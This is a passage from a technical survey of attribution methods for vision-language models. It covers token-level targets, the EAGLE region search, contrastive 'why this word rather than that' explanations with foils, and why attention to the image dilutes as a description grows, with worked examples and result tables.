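They keep the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold and use the sum of those tokens' log-probabilities as the target. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci", but named Van Gogh when given the blurred picture. But when the researchers scored the original answer with the blurred picture as input, the scores of the tokens "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci" hardly changed, because the preceding text already determined the name.

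Xing and colleagues always leave out the answer's first token, arguing that it often determines the sentence's structure. This is reasonable when the choice is between "The" and "A", but for a yes-or-no question it leaves out the answer itself. In the reply "Yes, the peacock's head is visible in the image", for example, the word "visible" may be easy to predict from the "Yes" before it.

The researchers used LLaVA-1.5 to compare the selected tokens with the joint probability of the whole answer on three sets of questions. Selection did better on four of six scores, with the largest gain in insertion on the MMStar questions (0.953 against 0.906). The joint probability did better on the other two, by 0.006 and 0.002, so it is a reasonable target for short answers. The researchers had also discarded questions whose answers barely depended on the image, which left less filler for selection to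 remove. Selection may have a larger advantage for a description of a hundred words, but this experiment didn't test that.

All of these weightings can hide the words that most need checking. When a model mentions an absent object because of learned associations, blurring the image may hardly change the word's probability, so selection drops it. In one of Shen's examples, the model wrongly mentioned noodles, and the word received little weight because the model's confidence in it was low. The overall map looks cleaner but no longer covers the mistake. Someone looking for invented objects should also see a list of the tokens that received little or no weight.

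### Searching for regions that are enough, and regions that are needed

EAGLE, the masking search of Chen and colleagues, divides the image into irregular regions that follow its edges. Let $V$ be the full set of regions, $S$ a subset and $T$ the chosen token positions. The method looks for subsets that make the following score large:

$$F(S) = \sum_{t \in T} p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_{t \in T} \big[1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\big].$$

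Each probability is also conditioned on the prompt and the preceding text. The left-hand sum is high if the regions in $S$ are sufficient, meaning the model would still write the words when given only those regions. The right-hand sum is high if the regions are necessary, meaning the words become unlikely when everything except $S$ is visible. The search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises $F$ most, until all are ranked. The size of the change in $F$ at each step determines how much the heatmap values of consecutively ranked regions differ.

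The searches for sufficiency and necessity both help. On captions by the 7B Qwen2.5-VL, searching for sufficiency alone gave almost the same insertion score as the full method but worsened the deletion score from 0.460 to 0.525. Searching for necessity alone nearly matched the full method's deletion score but lowered the insertion score from 0.701 to 0.618.

The formula adds the words' probabilities, whereas the span's log-probability adds their logarithms. Covering the hydrant lowers the probability of "fire" by 0.57 and of "hydrant" by 0.05, so the noun accounts for 8% of the total drop, compared with 2% in log-probability. The difference is greater for rare words. An image that raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.10 adds 4.6 nats but only 0.10 in probability, while one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 0.6 nats and 0.40 in probability. In a sentence with an unusual word, EAGLE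 may therefore favour the regions that support the more predictable words.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on COCO photographs, for which the models wrote one-sentence captions of at most 20 words. The insertion score starts from an empty image, restores regions in the map's order and averages the target's probability along the way. The deletion score removes regions in the same order, so a low value is better. Each cell gives EAGLE's result followed by the best result of any rival:

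| Model | Sentence, insertion | Sentence, deletion | Object word, insertion | Object word, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.597 / 0.530 | 0.455 / 0.517 | 0.640 / 0.409 | 0.205 / 0.381 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.648 / 0.533 | 0.435 / 0.489 | 0.735 / 0.513 | 0.163 / 0.280 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.701 / 0.561 | 0.460 / 0.507 | 0.811 / 0.577 | 0.213 / 0.317 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.767 / 0.627 | 0.465 / 0.573 | 0.862 / 0.632 | 0.171 / 0.352 |

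EAGLE's lead is larger for single words than for sentences. A sentence contains many tokens that stay likely regardless of the visual input, which leaves less room for any two methods to differ. When the researchers counted only tokens that changed by more than 0.2 with the whole image masked, EAGLE's insertion lead on the 7B Qwen model grew from 0.14 to 0.19. Its sentence-level lead was only 0.02 to 0.07 for answers to questions about images, where the question's wording makes much of the answer predictable.

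These scores favour EAGLE because its search is designed to keep the target likely as regions are restored and unlikely as they are removed, which is almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure. In the location test, which is more independent, the brightest point of EAGLE's word map fell inside the named object's box 78–81% of the time, against 58–67% for the best rival.

The search is slow because ranking $|V|$ regions takes $\tfrac12|V|^2 + \tfrac12|V|$ steps, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Each step scores a candidate subset and its complement, so the model has to process about 4,160 altered images. Using 36 regions reduces the search to 666 steps and lowers the sentence insertion score on the 7B Qwen model only from 0.701 to 0.687. A coarse division may therefore be good enough for a whole sentence, though small objects would share regions with their surroundings. The method saves memory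 because it needs no gradients. It used 18 GB on the 7B Qwen model, compared with 97 GB for the optimisation method of Xing and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues also object to judging a token by comparing the full image with no image. Some regions can raise a word's probability and others lower it, so the probability may be the same with the full image as with none even though the image matters. They propose tracking the probability as regions are added back in ranked order. Their formula sums how far the probability is above its lowest value, but their algorithm sums how far it is below its highest. For a word with a probability of 0.1 after one region and 0.9 after each of the other 63, the formula gives 50.4 and the algorithm gives 0.8. Both give zero for a word whose probability never changes. Anyone using this measure to choose tokens needs to check which version the software computes.

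### One wording or one meaning?

A span score explains one phrasing. Suppose the model could also have written "fireplug". With the full image, "fire hydrant" has a probability of 0.57 and "fireplug" 0.20. With a small part of the hydrant covered, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.42. The log-probability of "fire hydrant" falls by 0.49 nats, so its map will mark the covered part as important. Yet the probability that the model uses one of the two names is 0.77 in both cases, so covering that part changed the choice of word but not the meaning.

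If all the phrasings are known, their probabilities can be added before taking the logarithm, but a whole description has far too many phrasings for this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid the problem in MExGen, a method for text models. They remove part of the input, have the model write a new output and measure how similar it is to the original. One of their measures, BERTScore, compares the words of the two texts using vectors that reflect meaning in context. Applying this to an image description would mean covering a region, generating a new description and comparing the two.

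The choice between log-probability and text similarity considerably affects how parts of the input are ranked. On news summaries and questions about a passage, the researchers ranked the parts separately with log-probability and with each of five text-similarity measures. The similarity measures agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95, but their correlations with log-probability were only 0.43 to 0.58.

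In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations better reflected how the model had produced a summary, and 35% chose the log-probability ones. The survey measured how convincing the explanations looked, not how accurate they were. In the researchers' removal tests, log-probability performed well whichever measure of the effect they used, and they recommend it when a model's probabilities are available.

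Many commercial models return only text, so a meaning score may be the only option. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) demonstrates this approach on GPT-Vision, using the distance between answers in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a question involving speed about a picture of two cars, the saliency map lay almost entirely on the left-hand car, which suggests that the model had not compared the two.

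If the software regenerates the description by always taking the most probable token, changing a region can lower a word's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 without changing the text, and the meaning score will show no effect. A slightly larger drop may replace an early word and change everything after it. The new text also changes the prefix for later words, so this score is closer to the image's total effect than to its direct effect.

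Similarity measures can also score a description too highly when it has lost detail. Bousselham and colleagues give the example of a coucal, a kind of bird, that a model describes as "a bird" once part of the image is missing. In their early experiments, BERTScore rated such generic descriptions too highly, even when they came from blurred images. They therefore score a fixed text by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity detects the loss of the word "coucal", but it would also penalise a switch to an equally good synonym. A log-probability is the better target for finding out why the model wrote these exact words, while a meaning score is better for finding out what information the description depends on.

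### Sentences that name several objects

A map for a whole sentence doesn't show which region goes with which word. For "A grey horse stands beside a wooden fence", a good map covers the horse and the fence. Suppose the horse is brown, the fence is grey and the model has taken the colour from the fence. The sentence map could look the same, while a separate map for "grey" would fall on the fence. Similarly, for the caption that mentions a knife in a photograph of scissors, a sentence map would highlight the pie tin and the scissors, which wouldn't reveal the mistake.

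Two objects of the same kind are just as hard to tell apart. Bousselham and colleagues show separate maps for the two uses of "cat" in a sentence about a grey cat and an orange cat, and each map highlights the right cat. Adding the maps together removes the information about which use of the word refers to which cat.

Objects also share one brightness scale, so an object whose name is easy to predict can look unimportant. One of Chen and colleagues' example captions mentions a bride and groom, followed by a woman holding an umbrella. Suppose that covering the groom lowers the probability of the "and" after "bride" from 0.70 to 0.35 and of "groom" from 0.97 to 0.90, while covering the umbrella lowers the probability of "umbrella" from 0.80 to 0.02. The log-probability then falls by 0.77 nats for the groom's region and 3.69 for the umbrella's, so the umbrella looks almost five times as important.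 The groom is just as visible in the photograph, but the words "bride and" had already made "groom" easy to predict.

It is therefore better to make a separate map for each noun phrase, all on the same scale. These maps can be added later to make a sentence map, but a sentence map can't be split into its parts. EAGLE would need a new search for every phrase, because its choice of regions depends on the target. With a fixed set of masks, the same runs can supply the maps for all the phrases, since under teacher forcing each masked image gives a log-probability for every token in the description.

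## What changes when the question is why this word and not another?

A clean map for "horse" may show that the model used the animal's body, but the same body could also have led the model to write "donkey". Explaining why it wrote one word and not the other requires an attribution target that includes both.

The idea comes from the philosophy of explanation. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that explaining something means giving its cause. But events have many causes, and a cause that answers one question may be useless for another. Lipton's *Making a Difference* argues that many why-questions mean "why this rather than that?". A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves may explain why India had one and other countries did not.

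Lipton looks for a cause that is present on one side of the comparison and missing on the other. In one of his examples, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford sent none. If both universities invited him, the Monash invitation was still a cause of his going there, but it doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford.

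### Subtracting the score of a foil

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to language models. Their target is the score of the chosen token $w$ minus the score of a foil $f$. With log-probabilities as scores and $z$ for the logits, this is

$$\log p_w - \log p_f = \Big(z_w - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - \Big(z_f - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) = z_w - z_f.$$

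The softmax normaliser, which is the sum over the vocabulary, is the same for both words because both are candidates at the same step. It therefore cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. As a result, logits and log-probabilities give the same map for a contrast, though they can give different maps for a single word. The normaliser doesn't cancel in a difference between plain probabilities.

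To measure what an image region $r$ contributes, a researcher can cover it and see how far the chosen word's lead shrinks:

$$A_r = (z_w - z_f) - \big(z_w^{(r)} - z_f^{(r)}\big),$$

where $(r)$ marks the logits with the region covered. Yin and Neubig's erasure method does the same with words of a text. They also define gradient versions, which use the gradient of $z_w - z_f$ in place of the gradient of $z_w$.

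In an invented example, a model has written "A grey" and is about to write "horse":

| Image | Logit for "horse" | Logit for "donkey" | Lead of "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Body covered | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ears covered | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Covering the body lowers the logit for "horse" by 4, and covering the ears lowers it by 1, so an ordinary logit map scores the body four times as high. But the body supports "donkey" just as much, so covering it leaves the logit for "horse" 2 above the logit for "donkey". Covering the ears removes that lead, and "horse" goes from about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as likely as "donkey" to equally likely. Only the ears therefore explain why the model wrote "horse" rather than "donkey".

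A different foil can reverse the result. Suppose that "dog" has a logit of 5 in all three cases. The lead of "horse" over "dog" is then 5 with the complete image, 1 with the body covered and 4 with the ears covered. Covering the body now reduces the lead by 4, and covering the ears reduces it by 1.

An ordinary log-probability map already contains such comparisons, but it mixes them together. Because the probabilities sum to one, the gradient of the log-probability is also

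$$\nabla \log p_w = \sum_j p_j\,(\nabla z_w - \nabla z_j),$$

which is an average of the contrasts with every token in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. If "donkey" is the only likely rival, the ordinary gradient map and the contrastive one are identical after rescaling. If "pony", "mare" and "and" are also likely, the ordinary map mixes evidence about the animal's size, its sex and whether its coat has a second colour. A contrast also stays sensitive when the model is almost certain of its word, whereas the log-probability then barely moves.

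### Evidence from text models

Yin and Neubig's opening example is the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient maps usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. When the map instead compares "barking" with the foil "crying", it highlights "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it highlights "stop".

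To test this more widely, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". In each pair, a grammatical rule identifies the word that should settle the choice, here "Katherine". Their main measures include the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if that word always gets the highest score and 0.5 if it always comes second. Averaging their results over eleven sets of pairs gives:

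| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The foil helped modestly on average, but on GPT-Neo the contrastive gradient method did no better than random scores. In some sets the foil made the results worse. For "this mouse" against "this mice", where the deciding word comes immediately before the noun, it lowered the GPT-2 score for gradient × input from 0.98 to 0.51. The ordinary map probably did well there because it favours the preceding word. With an adjective in between, as in "this upset child", the foil raised the score from 0.35 to 0.45. Yin and Neubig found that, for most methods, the benefit grew with the distance between the evidence and the prediction.

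They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Gradient × input raised this to 64.0% without a foil and 65.6% with one, and erasure raised it to 63.1% and 64.6%. Adding a foil to erasure increased the share of maps the students called useful from 46.5% to 64.9%, but increased their accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

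Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, developed ALTI-Logit, a contrastive method that doesn't rely on gradients or erasure. Each layer of the model adds a vector to a running total, and the final total determines the logits, so the method can calculate how much each layer's attention block added to a word's logit from each position in the text. By the later layers, a position holds a mixture of several input tokens, so the method divides its contribution among them. In one of the paper's illustrations, two positions add 10 and 4 to a word's logit. An earlier token makes up half of the first position's content and a quarter of the second's, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6.

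The contrastive score of an input token $s$ is then a simple subtraction,

$$\Delta_{(w-f)\leftarrow s} = \Delta_{w \leftarrow s} - \Delta_{f \leftarrow s},$$

where $\Delta_{w \leftarrow s}$ is the number of logits that $s$ adds to $w$. For a sentence in which GPT-2 Small had to choose between "has" and "have", ALTI-Logit credited "report", the noun that the verb has to agree with, while the contrastive gradient and erasure methods did not. Across their grammatical tests, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without the division step ranked the expected evidence higher than those methods did. The division helped most when the evidence was far from the prediction. The scores leave out what the model's feed-forward blocks add to the logits, which Ferrando and colleagues studied separately.

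All these grammatical tests measure whether a map highlights the word a linguist would expect, but a model may get the grammar right by other means. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of Yin and Neubig's sets for this reason. In "Many people have", both "many" and "people" show that the subject is plural, so the model could use either.

### Choosing the foil

The runner-up, the token with the second-highest logit, can be chosen without judgement and is always a word the model might have written. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) used the runner-up label to explain text classifiers. A classifier has few labels, so its runner-up is always a rival answer. In an image description that begins "A grey horse", the runner-up to "horse" could be "donkey", but it could also be "mare", which is compatible with "horse", or "and", as in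 "A grey and white horse". The runner-up therefore shows what the model nearly wrote, but the kind of contrast it gives varies from word to word.

A foil from the same category as the chosen word, such as another animal or another colour, keeps the question fixed. There are usually several such foils, and some are interchangeable. Yin and Neubig grouped thousands of possible foils by the maps they produced. When the chosen word was "black", other colours formed one group, while words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English" formed another. One foil from each group may therefore be enough. They also looked for pairs of words where the model often predicted each word in place of the other. The same search over image captions could show whether the model confuses "horse" more often with "donkey" or with "pony".

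A researcher who doesn't want to depend on one foil can use a set $F$ of them:

$$z_w - \log \sum_{f \in F} e^{z_f}.$$

This score compares the probability of the chosen word with the combined probability of the alternatives. If $F$ contains every other token in the vocabulary, the score is the log-odds. The most likely foils dominate the sum. With "donkey" at a logit of 8 and "mule" at 5, the second term is 8.05, so adding "mule" hardly changes the result. Averaging the two logits would give 6.5, because it weights both words equally even though the model is much less likely to write "mule".

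When a description is wrong, the natural foil is the word that would have been right. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used such foils to study text models' failures on standard benchmarks. They had four language models propose the earliest token at which an answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that corrected the answer when substituted. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, partly because rounding in the software can shift the difference by about 0.5.

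Tan and colleagues started with 926 failures and found pairs that met these conditions for about a fifth of them, ranging from 17% on tasks for AI agents to 41% on mathematics. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but a small model wrote one where "and" would have been right. The small model's input map gave the word "commas" in the prompt no weight against the mistake, while a larger model's map gave it some. The researchers found such a clue in the input map for most failures in instruction following, coding and agent tasks, but many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. A wrong noun in an image description is probably easier to pair with a correction than a wrong step in a calculation.

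The caption "a pie tin with a knife in it" was given to a photograph that contains scissors but no knife. With "scissors" as the foil, the map would show which regions favoured "knife" and which favoured "scissors". If the region containing the scissors strongly favoured "scissors", the model had the right evidence but something else outweighed it. If the photograph had contained neither object, replacing "knife" with another noun would not correct the caption, because the error would be mentioning a second object at all. The better contrast would then be "with" against a full stop.

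### Foils that don't fit, and foils of several words

"Scissors" is a poor foil in that caption because the model has already written "a", and "a scissors" is ungrammatical. A constant penalty for the bad grammar would cancel out when the researcher compares the lead with and without a region. But the model may also respond less to the image when it scores a word that can't come next, and that effect doesn't cancel. A foil that breaks the grammar is useful only if the question is about grammar, as in Yin and Neubig's tests.

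One remedy is to use "pair", the start of "pair of scissors", as the foil. Another is to start the comparison one word earlier and contrast "a knife" with "scissors" after "with". This requires a contrast between two spans. With $u$ for the phrase that the model wrote, $v$ for the foil phrase and $y_{<a}$ for the text before both, the target is

$$\log p(u \mid I, q, y_{<a}) - \log p(v \mid I, q, y_{<a}).$$

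Teacher forcing supplies both terms of the comparison, so each masked image needs two fixed texts instead of one. The normaliser now cancels only at the first token where the phrases differ. After that token, the model predicts each phrase from a different prefix, with a different normaliser. The comparison must therefore add log-probabilities, because a sum of raw logits would depend on shifts that leave every probability unchanged.

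The same formula handles words that the tokenizer splits. If "donkey" consists of "don" and "key", comparing "horse" with "don" alone would also count every other word that starts with "don". The foil's score should include both pieces.

Dividing each score by its number of tokens can create a contrast where none exists. Suppose that covering the body lowers the log-probability of "horse" and "donkey" by 4 nats each, and that the whole drop for "donkey" falls on "don", the first of its two tokens. The sums are equal, so the body correctly gets a score of zero. The averages are 4 for "horse" and 2 for "donkey", so the body would look like evidence for "horse" over "donkey". Longer phrases tend to have lower probabilities, but the sums need no correction for length, because a fixed penalty for extra words cancels when the researcher compares the complete image with a masked one.

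The phrases also need to end at a sensible point. If the model wrote "horse trailer" and the foil is "horse", the difference between the scores is the log-probability of "trailer" after "horse", which is an ordinary target. Adding the foil's next word, such as "stands", restores the comparison.

For longer texts, the point where scoring stops can change which version scores higher. Suppose the model wrote "eating from a blue bucket" and the foil is "drinking from a blue bucket". "Eating" has a log-probability of −0.7 and "drinking" −1.2, so the model chose "eating". But a bucket is more predictable after "drinking", and the remaining words score −2.0 in the model's text and −1.3 in the foil. The full phrases then score −2.7 and −2.5, which puts the foil slightly higher. To explain the choice of verb, the target should stop after the verb. Including the rest explains why the image fits one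 complete statement better than the other. Tan and colleagues name phrase-level contrasts as future work, and there is little evidence yet about how well they perform.

### Contrasts with images

Two studies of vision-language models compare competing words, though neither makes contrastive maps of whole descriptions. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic images of implausible scenes. One picture showed a wolf howling at the sun, and its prompt ended with "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture but only 17% with it, when "sun" became the most likely word at 26%.

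For each of more than 400 examples, the researchers chose one word that fits common knowledge and one that fits the picture. They then projected the output of every attention head onto the vocabulary and recorded which of the two words it favoured. The 20 heads that most consistently favoured the picture's word directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head. The researchers then weakened these heads' attention to the image and strengthened the text attention of the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the common-knowledge word. This raised the share of cases in which LLaVA-NeXT preferred the common-knowledge word from 27% to 74%.

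The attention of the heads that favoured the picture's word also showed which parts of the image supported that word. Removing the 10–30% of visual tokens they attended to most made the model prefer the common-knowledge word much more often. In 20 images with outlines of the implausible object, Gemma 3's selected heads gave the object a median of 4.41 times as much attention as the background. The ratio was 1.74 for a gradient map and 0.92 for random heads. But the gradient map was for the logit of one word, while the researchers had chosen the heads by comparing two words. The test therefore doesn't show whether a gradient map for the "sun" logit minus the "moon" logit would have done as well. Ortu and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

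*Encoded but Unused* makes a comparison earlier in the process, inside the visual tokens. Its main example is a model that calls a red traffic light green, and the question is whether the visual tokens contained the evidence for "red". The method, VELens, projects each visual token onto the vocabulary at each layer $l$ and computes

$$s_l(k) = \frac{\text{number of competing tokens ranked below the best target token}}{\text{number of competing tokens}}$$

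for visual token $k$. The target tokens are the ways of writing "red", and the competing tokens are the names of other colours. If "red" ranks 12th in the vocabulary, "blue" 9th, "green" 40th and "yellow" 300th, the score is 2/3. VELens combines the scores within the object's box, and a simple classifier then uses the results from all layers to decide whether the evidence is present.

On about 6,000 photographs with questions about colour, material and shape, VELens combined with the best detector for the object itself reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. By this measure, the visual tokens held the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. VELens beat a detector that used the target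 word's probability without competing words, but that detector also reduced all the layers to one number, so the comparison doesn't show how much the competing words helped.

These scores show which colour the visual tokens favour, but not why the model answered "green". A contrastive map of the answer would start from the logit of "green" minus the logit of "red" and show which regions produced that difference.

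There is little direct evidence on contrastive maps for long descriptions. Recent mapping methods mostly start from a single target. Yuan and colleagues attribute a generated token or span, and Chen and colleagues explain words, sentences and invented objects. Shen found that the map for the wrongly mentioned "noodles" fell on an area that looked nothing like noodles. This shows that the picture didn't support the word, but contrasting "noodles" with the food that was actually there could also show whether the model had evidence for the right word.

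Results from translation suggest that foils may have a different effect late in a description. In one of Yin and Neubig's examples, a model translating into French wrote the formal "votre" for "your". The ordinary map highlighted only English words. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the map also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", formal words in the French text already written. Similarly, when a description mentions the horse a second time, a contrast with "donkey" may give most of the credit to the earlier text and almost none to the horse's ears, even if the ears determined the first mention. The margin between a correct word and a foil can also be used to check whether later words rely on facts already in the text.

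### Objections

The analyst chooses the foil, so two analysts can get different maps from the same word and image. Lipton accepts this dependence for explanations in general: a drought and a lack of food reserves can both be real causes of a famine, and which one explains it depends on the question. In a text example from Ross and colleagues, a model is asked where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and it answers "the drawer". The words "not in use" explain why it didn't answer "on the bed", while "clean" explains why it didn't answer "in the laundry hamper". A map without a foil still involves a choice, because the log-probability averages over all possible foils. An analyst could try many foils and show the most convincing map. Fixing the rule for choosing foils in advance and printing the foil beside the map make this harder.

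Contrasts also hide evidence that the two words share. In the map for "horse" rather than "donkey", the horse's body is blank, which is correct for that question, but a reader could conclude that the model ignored the body. Showing the drop for each word separately prevents this confusion. Covering the body lowers both words by 4, while covering a patch of sky lowers both by 0, yet both regions are blank in the contrastive map. When both drops are large, a small error in either can also look like a contrast, so faint regions deserve less trust there than where both drops are small.

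A more serious problem is that a foil doesn't make an unreliable attribution method reliable. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested several methods on text classification, always with the runner-up label as the foil. They hid the top-scoring 10% of a text's tokens and had a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text meant to produce the foil label. If the label didn't change, they hid another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A better method should need less hidden text. With their smallest editing model, the average percentages were:

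| Method, with a foil | Film reviews (SST-2), fine-tuned Gemma | Film reviews, instruction-tuned Gemma | News topics, fine-tuned Gemma | News topics, instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
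| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

Gradient norm and erasure clearly beat random selection on film reviews, especially for the fine-tuned model. On news topics, no method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-tuned model.

For KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled the target's map and the foil's map separately before subtracting them, which may have hurt both methods' results. Suppose two words contribute 4 and 3 to the target, and 4 and 0 to the foil. The true contrast is 0 and 3. Rescaling each map to unit length gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the target and 1 and 0 for the foil, so the first word, which contributes equally to both, gets −0.2 and looks like evidence for the foil. Subtracting the scores before rescaling avoids this.

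Every method in the study used a foil, so the results don't show whether foils helped or hurt. To test that for image descriptions, one would need to make ordinary and contrastive maps of the same words, then edit the regions each map ranks highest. For "horse" rather than "donkey", the better map would be the one whose top-ranked regions need the smaller edit to make the model write "donkey".

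## Why does attention to the image fall as a description grows?

When a description mentions a horse twice, the map for the second mention can be much fainter than the map for the first, with or without a foil. The model's attention to the image also usually falls as the text grows. Researchers measure this attention by adding up what each generated token gives to all the visual tokens, then averaging the sum over layers and heads. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a fixed total of attention is spread over more tokens as the text grows.

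### How far it falls

*IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) had eight models describe 500 COCO photographs and divided each description into 20 equal parts. Between the first part and the last, the share of attention on the image fell by between 53% (InternVL3) and 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in seven of the models. It fell by only 26% in InstructBLIP, which passes just 32 visual tokens to its language model. These are relative drops, so a share that goes from 50% to 10% has fallen by 80%. In the three models examined head by head, attention to the image fell in 91% to 99.5% of the heads, so a few unusual heads don't explain the average drop.

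Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, found a similar decline across 3,000 detailed captions by LLaVA-1.5. The remaining attention also shifted. Early in a caption it fell mostly on the main objects, but later more of it went to patches that attract attention throughout, whatever the text is about. Their proposed correction, SPARC, therefore strengthens attention only to visual tokens that have recently gained attention. When they strengthened attention to all visual tokens, the attention pattern became nearly static and the captions left out more of what was in the picture.

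The decline also appears in other long outputs. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, studied eight models that reasoned step by step about images. Image attention peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then decreased, and so did the highest image attention of any single head. Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, had models write out the coordinates of the points in scientific charts, which can take thousands of tokens. They recorded attention in one model, a version of Gemma 4 31B they had trained for this task. In all 50 real charts, image attention fell over the output and attention to the generated text rose.

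### Dilution

Before the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, each token has a positive weight, the exponential of its attention score. Suppose that the visual tokens have a total weight of 60, the prompt has 40, and each new token adds 1:

| Tokens written | Image share | Prompt share | Share of generated text | Image share ÷ prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.5 |
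| 50 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 500 | 10% | 7% | 83% | 1.5 |

After 100 tokens, the image's share has halved, although its weight is still 60. With $W_I$ for the weight of the image, $W_P$ for that of the prompt and $w$ for that of each new token, the share after $t$ tokens is

$$S_t = \frac{W_I}{W_I + W_P + wt}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1 - \frac{S_t}{S_0} = \frac{wt}{W_I + W_P + wt}.$$

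The expression on the right is the share of attention that goes to the generated text, so under pure dilution, attention to the image falls by that same fraction. If the generated text receives 80% of the attention, dilution alone can explain an 80% drop in the image's share.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, proved a more general version. If the image's weight has an upper limit and the average weight per text token has a lower limit, the image's share must fall at least as fast as $1/t$. They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe photographs in extreme detail, as if for a painter who could not see them, and the measured share roughly followed this curve. The ratio of the text's weight to the image's rose steadily at first, then levelled off at almost 100 to 1. In the invented example it would keep rising, so the weights of real tokens evidently change as the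 text grows. The ratio doesn't distinguish between the text gaining weight and the image losing it.

Jung and colleagues doubt that new text can explain the whole decline, because LLaVA-1.5 has far more visual tokens than text tokens. But the image's share of attention depends on the total weight of its tokens, not their number. Suppose 600 visual tokens with a weight of 0.1 each give the image 60 out of a total weight of 100. Adding 100 text tokens with a weight of 1 each doubles the total and halves the image's share.

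IKOD, a method by Yang and colleagues, is designed to counteract the dilution. At each step, it averages the keys and values of neighbouring text tokens in a second version of the KV cache, then adds the logits from this version to the ordinary ones. Merging the 100 tokens of the example into 20 groups of five would reduce their weight from 100 to 20 and raise the image's share from 30% to 50%. Yang and colleagues report that all eight models invented fewer objects and mentioned no fewer real ones. But merging also blurs the earlier text, so the improvement may come from weaker language cues as well as from the larger image share.

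### More than dilution

Dilution lowers the shares of the image and the prompt in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. If the image's weight in the example also dropped from 60 to 45 over 100 tokens, its share would be 24% instead of 30%, and its ratio to the prompt would fall from 1.5 to 1.1. In the chart study, this ratio fell in 38 of the 50 charts, so the image's weight seems to have dropped in most of them. The ratio is an imperfect measure because the prompt's weight can change too. If the model attends more to its instructions late in the output, the ratio falls even though the image's weight has stayed the same.

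An experiment on captions suggests that length still accounts for most of the decline. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured image attention at words for objects that first appeared in a caption's fifth sentence or later. They measured it again at the same words after deleting all the preceding sentences or replacing them with sentences unrelated to the image. Deleting the sentences raised image attention considerably, but replacing them changed it little. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attribute about 93% of the change to position alone.

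So for a newly mentioned object, the amount of earlier text matters much more than its content. The 93% includes dilution and any effect of the greater distance between the word and the visual tokens. The study used only the first mention of each object, so the figure doesn't cover repeated mentions, where the content of the earlier text should matter most.

### Three explanations for the rest

Three explanations could account for the part of the fall that dilution leaves over, and each makes different predictions:

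| Explanation | Which late words should draw less on the image? | What should happen to accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
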